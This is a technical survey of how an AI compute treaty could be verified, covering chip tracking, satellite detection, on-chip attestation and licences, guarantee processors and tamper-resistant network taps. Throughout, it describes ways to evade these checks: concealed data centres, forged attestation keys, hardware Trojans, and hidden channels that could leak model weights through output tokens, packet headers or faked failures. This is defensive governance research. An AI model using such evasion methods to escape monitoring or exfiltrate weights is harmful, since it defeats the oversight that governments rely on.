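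Beijing might reject such software anyway. The Decoder reports that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain backdoors that give the United States access. Nvidia denies that they do. For American export controls, CSET recommends that an independent body run the landmark servers, but the US Commerce Department would certify that body. A treaty would need servers and software that both governments could examine.

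### How large a hidden cluster could be

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and about 3.4 million belong to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder. Epoch identified facilities that hold about 3 million chips, or 15% of the stock, although it looked only for large facilities.

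Koopmanschap and Barten use these figures to estimate the largest possible hidden cluster, which would hold every missing chip in one place. They don't count chips with a known owner as hidden, which leaves at most 4.5 million. They expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving "on the order of a million".

That is a loose limit. A million H100s could do $10^{27}$ FLOP in 29 days, so the limit doesn't rule out a violation of even the most permissive ceiling in the previous section. It also depends on the production total being correct, which is least certain for China. Chips with a known owner can also be hidden. A company that Epoch lists as the owner of 500,000 chips could keep 50,000 of them in an unreported building, perhaps on its government's orders. About 12.7 million chips have a known owner but are outside the buildings that Epoch has identified. The limit becomes useful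 once inspectors can require every known owner to show them the chips.

### Searching by satellite, aircraft and electricity use

Epoch AI starts its searches with news, permits and company documents, then uses satellite images to confirm what it has found. Its *Methodology* lists three features that distinguish an AI data centre from above: cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Images taken over months also show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs, which makes them a useful check on what companies say. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists studied sites in Memphis and in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and found that company announcements did not match the activity on the ground.

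Finding a hidden data centre without documents is much harder. Searchers have to rely mostly on signs of cooling, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what a searcher could see for data centres of three sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Visible from above | Similar electricity users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a fairly small building | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
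| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Thousands of data centres, large hotels and cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of businesses in the United States alone |

At the largest of these sizes, the building stands out because it has a lot of cooling for its floor area. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. But 3% of a million small buildings is 30,000, so the searcher also needs other evidence, such as the type of tower or a new substation.

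The main test of satellite detection that Koopmanschap and Barten cite used Joshua Clymer's 2025 data centre classifier. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The smallest included a university cluster. Four sites are too few to show where detection begins to fail, and none was between 3.2 and 10 MW. The program's perfect score on the large sites also doesn't show how often it mistakes other buildings for data centres. If it did so for 1% of buildings, a search of a million would produce 10,000 false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller sites.

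Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle, but their pictures also show only the outside of a building. They also need permission to fly over the site, which a government that is hiding something will refuse. Wasil and colleagues use the arms-control term "national technical means" for methods that need little or no access to the other country, and satellites are the clearest example.

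Electricity records could reveal a data centre in a building that looks ordinary from the outside. Most businesses use much less power at night, while a data centre's use stays high and flat. A 10 MW site would stand out in these records but would be hard to identify, because cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. American officials have counted 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Estimates of how many data centres exist are also probably too low, particularly for China. Combining electricity records with overhead imagery helps, since a building that looks like a warehouse from above may use far more electricity than a warehouse would. But the prover's power companies hold the records, so the verifier would need their cooperation and a way to check that the records were genuine.

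Failing to detect small data centres matters more under a treaty with a low compute ceiling. A site of 10,000 H100s needs less than three days to perform $10^{24}$ FLOP but almost eight years to perform $10^{27}$. Under the higher ceiling, a single site too small for satellites to find would pose little danger. The prover would have to link many such sites to exceed it, which is a real possibility. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch warns that data centres below 100 MW, many of which it may miss, could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

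### Deliberate concealment

Nobody was trying to hide the sites in these estimates. A state could hide its chips underground, or in an aluminium smelter or existing data centre, where heavy power use is normal. It could also generate its own electricity to keep the site out of the grid's records. Sensors that pick up vibrations from pumps and fans might find an underground site, but only if they were placed nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching. Dampers on the machines could defeat them. Intercepting communications is unlikely to help much, because the heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

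Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide. They admit that this is largely a judgement, since there is little research on concealment. A site of that size needs builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk, so a government may be more likely to learn of it from an informant than from satellite images.

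Tracking new chips makes the problem easier over time. If it works, no new chips can reach a hidden site, so the verifier has to search only for those the prover held back when the treaty began, and these will wear out. But better algorithms let the remaining hidden chips do more. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, 10,000 hidden chips can do after two years what takes 90,000 today.

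## Using checks built into AI chips

An inspector who has counted a chip still doesn't know what it computes. Several research groups propose "hardware-enabled mechanisms", functions in a chip or in the equipment next to it that report how the owner uses the chip or limit what the owner can do with it. These would work continuously without an inspector on site, and some could confirm that a company followed a rule without revealing anything about its models. But the verifier would rely on a device that sits in the prover's data centre and may come from the prover's own companies.

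### How a chip reports on its own work

Most of these proposals build on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. Cloud companies already use it to show customers that a rented server is secure. Adapted to a treaty, the procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer burns a private key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only the chip can sign with the private key, but anyone can check the signature with the public one.
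2. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, the low-level code that controls it, and rejects anything else. Engineers call this secure boot.
3. The chip computes a hash of the code and settings it has loaded. The verifier sends an unpredictable number, and the chip signs the hash and the number together.
4. While the chip works, protected software adds a signed hash of each program and dataset to a log.
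5. The verifier receives the log, or a signed summary of it, and compares it with what the prover declared.

Without the unpredictable number, a prover could save one honest report and send it again every day. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which describes a design for grant evaluation, explains that such a number prevents these replays.

The log needs protection from the machine's owner, who could otherwise edit it. A trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that encrypts its memory, provides this protection because even the operating system can't read or change what is inside. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on records of this kind to document how a developer trained a model.

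Suppose a company declares that 1,000 chips spent March running an approved chatbot. If the hashes in the chips' reports match the approved software, and nobody has tampered with the chips, the chips loaded that software. But they could also have run other software that the reports don't show. Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer can always use different software without built-in logging. The verifier would see only a gap in the record and would have to work out what the chips did during that time.

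Much of this already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how close each of 20 mechanisms is to use. The table combines Ansari's assessment of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, with Petrie and Aarne's account of the software.

| Part | What exists | What a treaty would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | Burned into the chip at manufacture | Confidence that nobody has a copy |
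| Secure boot | Checks signed firmware | Resistance to an owner with laboratory equipment |
| Attestation | Works, for cloud security | Reports that cover thousands of chips on one job |
| Usage counters | Count FLOP, memory accesses and data traffic | Counters that the owner can't alter |
| Workload log | Early commercial software | Automatic checks that keep the contents secret |

The counters already count FLOP, so they look like the quickest way to enforce a limit on training compute. But Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat because firmware can access them.

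Scale is another gap, because large training runs use thousands of chips and, in April 2025, Nvidia's protected mode did not yet cover jobs that ran on several at once. The company had suggested that its next generation would. Ansari finds overall that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari rates ordinary attestation as "near-term", but attestation that could withstand a hostile government still requires research.

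### Licences that run out

Attestation only reports on a chip, while other mechanisms would stop it from breaking a rule in the first place. The simplest is an expiring licence, which would have to be renewed periodically for the chip to keep working. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes this mechanism, under the name offline licensing, as a way to enforce export controls.

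Ansari describes how this works in a later, more detailed design. The chip generates a random number and passes it to the licensing authority. The authority returns a signed licence with a computing allowance. The chip checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuits, then reduces the allowance as it works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or, in another version, slows to 1% of its normal speed. The random number prevents the owner from using the same licence twice.

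For example, an allowance of $10^{20}$ FLOP would last an H100 about 2.9 days at the speed assumed earlier. Ten thousand H100s with one such licence each could do at most $10^{24}$ FLOP before they all needed new licences. An authority that renewed licences in small amounts could therefore ask questions before a large run finished.

Petrie estimates that existing chips could support a basic version within a year through a firmware update. The chips would need secure boot, secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, and rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling old firmware. The chips' designer would also have to cooperate, because secure boot rejects any update that the designer hasn't signed.

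Building licences into the hardware takes longer but makes them harder to remove. The detailed design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling circuitry the chip needs to work. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that a block would need more than 40,000 transistors if it also had defences against physical attack.

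A licence measures how much a chip computes but not what the computation is for, so a year of chatbot service could use up the same allowance as a forbidden training run. Petrie and Aarne suggest making each renewal depend on evidence that earlier work complied, which would make the licence a way to enforce other checks. Whoever issues the licences could also switch off a rival's data centres, and any treaty using them would have to address that danger.

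### Slow connections between groups of chips

Another kind of limit would hinder large training runs by restricting communication between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange adjustments to its weights, whereas chips that run a finished model mostly receive questions and send back text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for instance, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and an outside connection that carries only enough data for text. The verifier would have to inspect the cables and network equipment but wouldn't need to see any code.

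A rough calculation shows why this could work. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chip in a large inference cluster produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and that the usual format for streaming them to customers takes about 200 bytes per token. A group of 128 chips would send 51 megabytes a second. If several groups tried to train a model with 100 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, every full exchange of adjustments would be 200 gigabytes and take 65 minutes over that connection. A run with 10,000 exchanges would need about 450 days just to send the data.

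However, developers have learned to train with far less communication. If they exchange only a hundredth as much data, as in the Google DeepMind work mentioned earlier, the 450 days become four and a half. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights whose developers trained it over ordinary internet connections, exchanging adjustments every 38 minutes. Under the cap in this example, each exchange would take six and a half minutes, so the cap would hardly have slowed training.

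The verifier could respond by lowering the cap. Most of the 200 bytes is packaging, and a token needs only about 17 bits. If companies added the packaging outside the restricted group, the connection could be roughly 90 times slower and still carry the same text. For now, that would cancel most of the developers' gain, but the connection would be too slow for images and video. Ansari finds no published analysis of which cap would stop frontier training without hindering legitimate work.

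The size of the groups also matters, because a group of 128 H100s can train a model without any outside connection. It would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about seven and a half months, but would need more than 600 years to reach $10^{27}$. Bandwidth caps therefore suit a treaty with a high compute ceiling better than one with a low ceiling. They also don't stop a group from producing text that another site uses for training.

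Ansari calls limits built into the chips speculative, but expects that limits in the surrounding network equipment could be ready fairly soon. External limits also have an advantage for a treaty because inspectors can see the cables.

### A processor that enforces agreed rules

The most ambitious proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), combines reporting and enforcement. It would put a small "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip or group of chips and seal them together inside a secure enclosure. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could inspect it, encrypt it and sign statements about it.

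To check compliance with a limit on training compute, each guarantee processor would record how much computation its chip contributed to training a model. The processors would then combine their records over encrypted connections and issue one signed statement, for example that the training used less than $10^{24}$ FLOP. The verifier would learn neither the exact figure nor anything about the model. With different software, the same device could confirm a chip's rough location, or encrypt a model's weights before they leave so that only certain other chips can decrypt them.

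The guarantee processor can check an AI chip's work by repeating only part of it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips contain 192 similar computing units, and Petrie and Aarne want the processor to be able to double-check one of them, which takes about 1/192 of the chip's power. It could pick the unit at random, much as a treaty verifier samples records.

The processor would accept a new rule only if every state named in the agreement had signed it, so neither the United States nor China could change the rules alone. It could also require an update at regular intervals, say every three months, and block the AI chip if none arrived. Regular updates would keep security software current, but if the governments quarreled and one refused to sign, the chips could be blocked. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore plan for a baseline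 set of rules to fall back on.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but warn that early ones may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. One early prototype relies on detailed measurements of a chip's power use, which falls far short of inspecting everything the chip sends and receives. Fitting the processor to existing machines would save time. Petrie and Aarne favour using the network card for this, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the data centre, because it already handles the traffic between servers and operators can swap it for another manufacturer's.

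Even with perfect enforcement, a state that makes its own chips could get around the arrangement by producing some without guarantee processors, so both governments would still have to watch the factories.

### Trusting the other side's silicon

All these mechanisms assume that the chip does what its designers say. In a treaty between rivals, each side has reason to doubt this. Beijing suspects that Nvidia's chips may contain backdoors, and American officials would be just as wary of a compliance report signed by a Huawei chip.

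A signature on a chip's report shows only that the signer holds a key the manufacturer has certified. If a government ordered a manufacturer to certify extra keys and hand them over, the government could use them to sign reports from chips that don't exist, and the rival's verifier would find nothing wrong with the signatures.

Someone could also maliciously alter the chip's circuits. Security researchers call such a change a hardware Trojan. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, notes that the risk is greatest in the early stages of design and manufacture. A Trojan might leak a private key, or stop a counter when it receives a secret signal. It can stay dormant until then, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it.

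In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed ways to attack a chip before it reaches its owner and ways to detect such attacks. Designers often buy parts of a chip's design from other companies, and one of those parts could contain a Trojan. A factory could subtly change the chemical treatment of the silicon without changing the wiring. Someone could swap in a different piece of silicon during packaging. Software updates cannot repair any of this. Ilhan and colleagues conclude that no single technique protects well enough. They recommend several layers of checks, carried out by neutral bodies and strictest for the most critical chips.

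Inspectors who open some chips and compare them with the design can still miss a backdoor. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) shows how. Designers assemble chips from a library of small ready-made circuits called standard cells. Dorschel and colleagues compared the cells in electron microscope images of four chips, made with processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. In every library they found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same, or nearly the same, from the back of the chip. Usually one cell gives the opposite output of the other. By swapping such cells in the design of a small open-source processor, they created a backdoor that gives an attacker extra privileges and that the same type of inspection would miss.

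Better microscopes won't necessarily solve this, because the resemblance comes largely from the cells themselves. It was also most common in the smallest of the four processes, which is a bad sign for AI chips because they use much smaller ones. More expensive imaging that reveals the chemical treatment might distinguish some pairs. Dorschel and colleagues didn't test whether electrical measurements would.

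They do offer a practical remedy: a designer can identify the lookalike cells in advance and leave them out, with little effect on the chip's size or speed. This is hard to impose on Nvidia's or Huawei's main chips but quite realistic for a guarantee processor, which is small and could use an older manufacturing process. The remedy protects only against swapped cells, so a factory could still get past it by changing the chemical treatment.

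Detailed inspection destroys the chip, so it can cover only a sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in a thousand. If a batch contains 1,000 altered devices, the chance of picking at least one is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

The chance that sampling detects an altered device rises above 99% when there are 5,000 of them, and is under 10% when there are 100. Sampling therefore works fairly well against a prover who needs thousands of altered chips for a secret training run, but badly against theft of a model's weights, because a single altered device may be enough to get them out of the protected system.

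### Physical attacks, seals and chip fingerprints

A prover can also attack a genuine chip after it arrives. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack on the trusted execution environments of current Intel and AMD server processors. It requires physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers extracted secret keys, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. They then showed that someone with these keys could also defeat Nvidia's attestation and run AI work without protection while the attestation reports indicated that it was protected. That autumn, another team published Battering RAM, an attack on older types of memory that used a device costing about $50.

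Manufacturers never promised protection against these attacks. Ansari notes that such systems generally aren't designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks, because they exist to protect a customer's data in a cloud company's guarded building. Under a treaty, however, the building's owner is the party under suspicion.

Ansari argues that physical attacks by a government still don't scale, because opening and editing thousands of chips one by one in a laboratory would be extremely expensive, and that sabotage in the supply chain is therefore the greater worry. This argument is convincing for laboratory work but much less so for attacks that use cheap, reusable equipment. To fake reports for 5,000 chips, installed eight to a server, a state would have to tamper with 625 servers, which would be tedious but well within a government's means.

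The natural defence is to seal the hardware in an enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors if someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one immediately erases the private key if opened, and may also destroy parts of the chip. Petrie and Aarne think tamper-evident enclosures are enough for verification, which aims to catch cheating later. Rules that a chip enforces by itself need a tamper-responsive enclosure, because otherwise an owner could break open the enclosure and keep using the chip without the rules.

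Companies have sold tamper-responsive enclosures for decades, mostly to protect the small processors that handle encryption keys for banks and similar customers. In 2025 only four products on the market, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest American security rating. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although researchers did break an older IBM model. It is unclear how well the four would withstand an attack by a state. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out a great deal of heat without giving an attacker a way in.

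Seals and cameras are much simpler, and nuclear inspectors have long experience with them. Some Cold War seals turned out to be breakable, but Petrie and Aarne argue that it would still be hard to break the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

Another defence is the physically unclonable function, a circuit that calculates a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. It recalculates the key whenever the chip needs it, so there is no stored key to steal. The same method works for an enclosure with a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, so the calculation gives a different key and the chip can no longer sign valid reports.

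Unlike active sensors, these fingerprints need no battery. But calculating the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. The fingerprints are also better at protecting reports than at disabling chips. Losing the key would disable a chip only if the key protected something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. A state that obtained that firmware once, perhaps from one disloyal employee of the manufacturer, could then unlock every chip it had opened.

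Cankaya doubts that anyone will achieve full protection against a highly capable state soon, if ever. In Cankaya's design, seals and fingerprints are useful extra layers, but cameras, sensors or guards would still watch the hardware while it operates. The design therefore loses one of the main advantages of built-in checks, which is that they could work without outsiders in the building.

### Jointly trusted chips, or none

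Researchers disagree about what to do next. Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues want to develop security chips that both sides can trust. Development could start from an open design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which anyone can study. Experts from each country would question every design choice, and the designers would have to justify it. Aarne and Petrie recall old suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards. This kind of review should catch such weaknesses. If a government still objected, the two sides could design a new chip together from the beginning.

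The factories would need supervision too. Aarne and Petrie propose on-site cameras and inspectors from each bloc, testing by someone other than the manufacturer, and random allocation of the finished devices, so that a buyer who had arranged for a compromised batch couldn't be sure of receiving it.

For governments that can't cooperate even this far, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each device contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc. Both would do the same calculations, and the device would lock if their answers differed. A backdoor in one would be useless unless the other had a matching one. The second processor might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the price of the AI chip. The design still requires an enclosure that both sides trust, because an attacker could otherwise tamper with the part that compares the answers. They suggest nesting several enclosures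 from different blocs inside one another.

Cankaya recommends that the field largely stop trying to build processors that two rival states can both trust, and that governments treat any foreign chip as untrustworthy, even after inspection. Cankaya's best evidence comes from nuclear arms control, where researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides would accept and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. AI accelerators, by contrast, are among the most complex objects people manufacture. Cankaya would instead have each government rely on its own processors, which check one another's results, and connect them with optical parts simple enough for both governments to examine.

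The two camps disagree less than this suggests, because a device with one processor from each bloc already avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust. They still disagree mainly about where the checks should sit. A guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure can stop a forbidden run, and could operate in a building that the verifier rarely visits. Cankaya's equipment would record evidence for later tests, in a building under constant watch. It would not enforce the rules automatically, but neither government would have to trust the other's claims about what is inside a sealed box.

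For a treaty within the next few years, Cankaya has the stronger case, largely because new chips take years to develop and adopt. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a manufacturer would need one to four years to build the mechanisms into all its leading designs, and that the new chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier development. A manufacturer that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne were aiming for large-scale deployment by 2027, which is one reason they are interested in add-on devices. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one such device could be ready for existing chips after less than two years of design and testing.

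Even after new chips "displace" the old ones, millions of old chips would still work and would lack the new mechanisms. Ansari stresses that delay also makes a new security feature harder to require, because this is easiest while a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips, and China is working hard to change that.

The attestation in today's chips could still provide supporting evidence. Petrie and Aarne think it is probably insecure against a sophisticated owner with free access to the hardware, but that it could serve as a stopgap alongside seals, extra sensors and intelligence agencies looking for signs of tampering. A prover who forges a chip's log must commit to a detailed, hour-by-hour false account of what the chip did, and measurements that don't depend on the chip can then contradict that account.

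## Recording data traffic with devices outside the chips

AI chips receive instructions and return results through cables, so a device on the cable, called a network tap, can record this traffic without relying on the chips' own reports. Cankaya points out that the Frankfurt stock exchange already uses 60 network taps to record its traffic for regulators.

A tap works with Nvidia's chips or Huawei's, including those already installed, so a treaty wouldn't have to wait years for new hardware. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley mostly agreed on adding external devices to existing data centres. Cankaya wants equipment that governments could deploy within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%.

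The bandwidth caps described earlier are also external, and they are simpler than recording devices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which caps separated training from inference. But a cap leaves no record of which model ran or what it produced, so it can't enforce a list of approved models.

### From a customer's request to a hash

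Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. In Cankaya's system, the request travels through a tapped cable to a group of perhaps a few hundred chips, and the model's summary returns through the same cable a word or so at a time. The cable also carries other customers' conversations, file transfers and engineers' commands, and the tap treats all this traffic the same way. It groups the passing packets (the small units in which networks send data), computes a hash of each group's contents, and sends the verifier only the hashes.

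Because the tap doesn't interpret the data, it can consist of fixed circuits with no software to hack. It also doesn't report the time, because the last digits of a very precise timestamp could conceal a message. Instead, the two governments each note when a hash arrives.

The prover keeps the original traffic and writes a "manifest", a list of which hashes cover which files and conversations. It might list hashes 5,001 to 5,040 as covering the contract summary. The manifest helps the verifier choose what to examine, even if the verifier doesn't trust it. If the verifier later demands the original traffic for those 40 hashes and it matches them, computers in an isolated facility test whether the declared model produced the summary.

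Besides costing less, recording traffic first and testing it later lets the verifier recheck old records with better software, so a cheater also has to evade tests developed after the recording was made.

### How each side watches the other's device

The verifier relies on the tap, but the tap handles the prover's secrets, so each government has reason to distrust a tap built by the other. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya proposes a solution called "watching the watchers", in which the verifier supplies the tap and the prover sees everything that leaves it.

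The prover can check the tap's honesty using passive optical splitters. The simplest kind is two glass fibres melted together, so that light entering one continues down both. A splitter on the tap's outgoing cable gives the prover an exact copy of what the verifier receives. The prover also has the original traffic, so it can compute the same hashes on its own computers and compare them with the tap's. A wrong hash, or any extra data, would reveal a dishonest tap.

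Correct hashes could still carry a hidden message in their exact timing or in slight variations in the light. The prover therefore adds a relay after the tap. The relay converts the light into an electrical signal and then into new light, which it sends at times the prover chooses. So that the verifier can be sure the relay doesn't change the hashes, a second splitter sends a copy of the relay's output back to the tap, which compares the copy with the hashes it sent.

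Messages from the verifier into the site, such as a demand for certain records, need a one-way link. Cankaya would put a laser but no light detector at the sending end, a detector but no laser at the receiving end, and a component between them that blocks light coming back. The prover can also watch this link through splitters.

The two governments need to jointly trust only these optical parts, which contain no computing circuits. They can examine the parts under a microscope or take a random sample to a laboratory. Each government must still be able to trust its own processors, and Cankaya thinks even that is hard unless the processors are very simple.

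Cross-checking can also show only that two devices disagree, not which one is at fault. Cankaya lists raising an alarm that the other government can't suppress as an unsolved problem. A verifier could also use deliberate faults in its device to send information, since each fault can signal one bit. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

### The Secure Gateway Device

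Cankaya and colleagues apply these ideas to the cables between a site's AI chips and the outside world. They describe a Secure Gateway Device that would intercept the traffic on every cable. In a typical data centre, it would sit just inside the gateway that decrypts customers' messages, so that it hashes readable text.

The device has to do more than hash because the prover could hide messages in parts of the traffic that the hashes don't cover. Every packet has a header, which works like the address on an envelope. Some header fields can hold almost any number, including the "port", which helps computers tell connections apart. A computer could send one hidden bit with each connection by picking port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1. When the data centre opens the connection itself, it has about 28,000 ports to choose from, enough to hide almost 15 bits in each connection.

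The gateway device therefore overwrites these fields with random numbers and keeps a table of the changes, so that replies still reach the right computer. Fixed numbers would be simpler, but outsiders could predict them and hijack connections. Neither government can supply the random numbers alone, since it could use them to send messages. The two sides generate them together with a digital coin toss. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it with a hash. The devices then reveal their numbers and combine them, writing a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they match. If one side picks 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, and it is random as long as at least one of them chose randomly.

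Information could also be hidden in the timing of packets, with a slightly early packet meaning 0 and a late one 1. To prevent this, the device holds packets for, say, 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule. The order of packets from different customers could carry even more information, so the device would send a fixed number of packets for each connection, always in the same sequence. The delay is negligible for a customer waiting several seconds for an answer.

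#### Storing the traffic

The prover has to store all the data it might later need to produce. At the earlier figures of 2,000 tokens a second per chip and 200 bytes per packaged token, Cankaya and colleagues' example site of 100,000 chips sends 40 gigabytes a second, or 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives for a year's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the site. This storage estimate is deliberately pessimistic. Software can recreate the packaging, and the tokens alone need only about 13 petabytes.

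The number of packets covered by each hash affects both secrecy and storage. If each hash covered one token, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens in advance and read every conversation. Cankaya and colleagues show that hashing 100 packets together makes this guessing infeasible. It also reduces the hashes the verifier must store from 200 petabytes a year to 2. But the groups shouldn't be very large, because checking one hash requires repeating the computation for its whole group. If a hash covered a month of traffic, the verifier would have to repeat a month of computation.

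#### What could still leak out

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. A model can often continue a sentence in several equally good ways, and a dishonest prover could use the choice to encode a message. Repeating the computation exposes most such tampering. But chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the test has to tolerate small deviations, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. For a site with 200,000 chips working at full capacity,

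$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 4\times10^{7}\ \text{bits per second}.$$

At 40 megabits a second, the prover could send a secretly trained one-terabyte model out of the site in under three days. This worst case assumes that the prover controls every answer and has accomplices outside to collect them. Still, it means the device can't reliably keep a forbidden model inside unless the verifier can repeat computations almost exactly.

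Faking hardware failures would leak far less data. Judging by Meta's experience of training Llama 3, a site of this size has about 96 genuine failures a day. If each failure cuts off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the point where the answer stops can encode 13 bits. That adds up to roughly 1,000 bits a day, and a prover who faked many more failures would attract attention.

#### What exists so far

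The Secure Gateway Device is only a design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled 39 megabits a second, about one eight-thousandth of what their example site would send. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time.

Others have built parts of it. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a commercial network switch to remove hidden signals from packet headers and timing. But the Rice switch, like the stock exchange's taps, relies on its owner being honest. Cankaya would prefer a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, so a saboteur at the factory can't know them in advance. Cankaya reported in 2026 that nobody had yet made an FPGA version of the Rice device.

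In *Network Traffic Hashing*, the firm Amodo Design reports testing the hashing step on an ordinary server with a 32-core processor. The server received data over a link that carries 400 gigabits a second, a common speed in AI data centres. It could hash everything when packets held 1,500 bytes or more, but fell behind at 512 bytes and below. That range includes Cankaya and colleagues' worst case, in which each packet carries one token and is about 200 bytes. Larger packets or more servers would solve this at the boundary, but Amodo doubts that a server on every internal link would be acceptable at a site with 10,000 or more of them. Nvidia's specialised network processor would take up less space, but reached only 162 gigabits a second. Amodo plans to try FPGAs next.

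These results are less encouraging for Cankaya's design than they appear. The functions that kept up with 1,500-byte packets use a secret key, which the prover needs to recompute their output. But a prover who has the key might be able to construct a false record with a matching code, because these functions don't guarantee security against someone who knows it. BLAKE3, the only keyless function tested, kept up only with 9,000-byte packets. Cankaya and colleagues propose another keyless function, SHA-3, and calculate that a $4,000 FPGA could run it fast enough.

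### At the boundary or between the chips

Taps can also record traffic inside a data centre. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya compares the options for tapping a unit of 256 Nvidia chips.

| Position of the taps | What the traffic shows | Data rate per 256 chips | What taps could record | Cost as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site boundary | Requests, answers, commands and files | About 0.8 gigabits a second for a text service | Hashes of everything | Under 0.01% |
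| Between chips and storage | Which models and datasets the chips load, and when they save a model in training | About 3,000 gigabits a second | Hashes of everything | 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Between groups of chips | Intermediate results of the calculations | About 205,000 gigabits a second | Random samples, perhaps 0.01% | 0.2 to 1.5% |

The boundary is cheap to monitor because a chatbot produces so little text for the amount of computing it needs. Even if real traffic were 100 times the estimate, taps for a site with 200,000 chips would cost about $885,000 in parts. xAI's Colossus 1, a site of that size, cost around $9.3 billion. However, the traffic estimate assumes that the site mainly serves text. If the site trained a model jointly with other data centres, it would send far more data across the boundary.

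Traffic between chips is more direct evidence of training, because it includes the adjustments to the model's weights, but there is far too much of it to store. Cankaya suggests putting a splitter on every cable and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen cable at a time to a recorder, so that any exchange might be sampled. The sampled numbers are so specific to one computation that the verifier can compare them with the declared training run. However, the prover can't keep all of the original traffic, so the recorder might have to store the samples itself, and it would then hold some of the prover's secrets.

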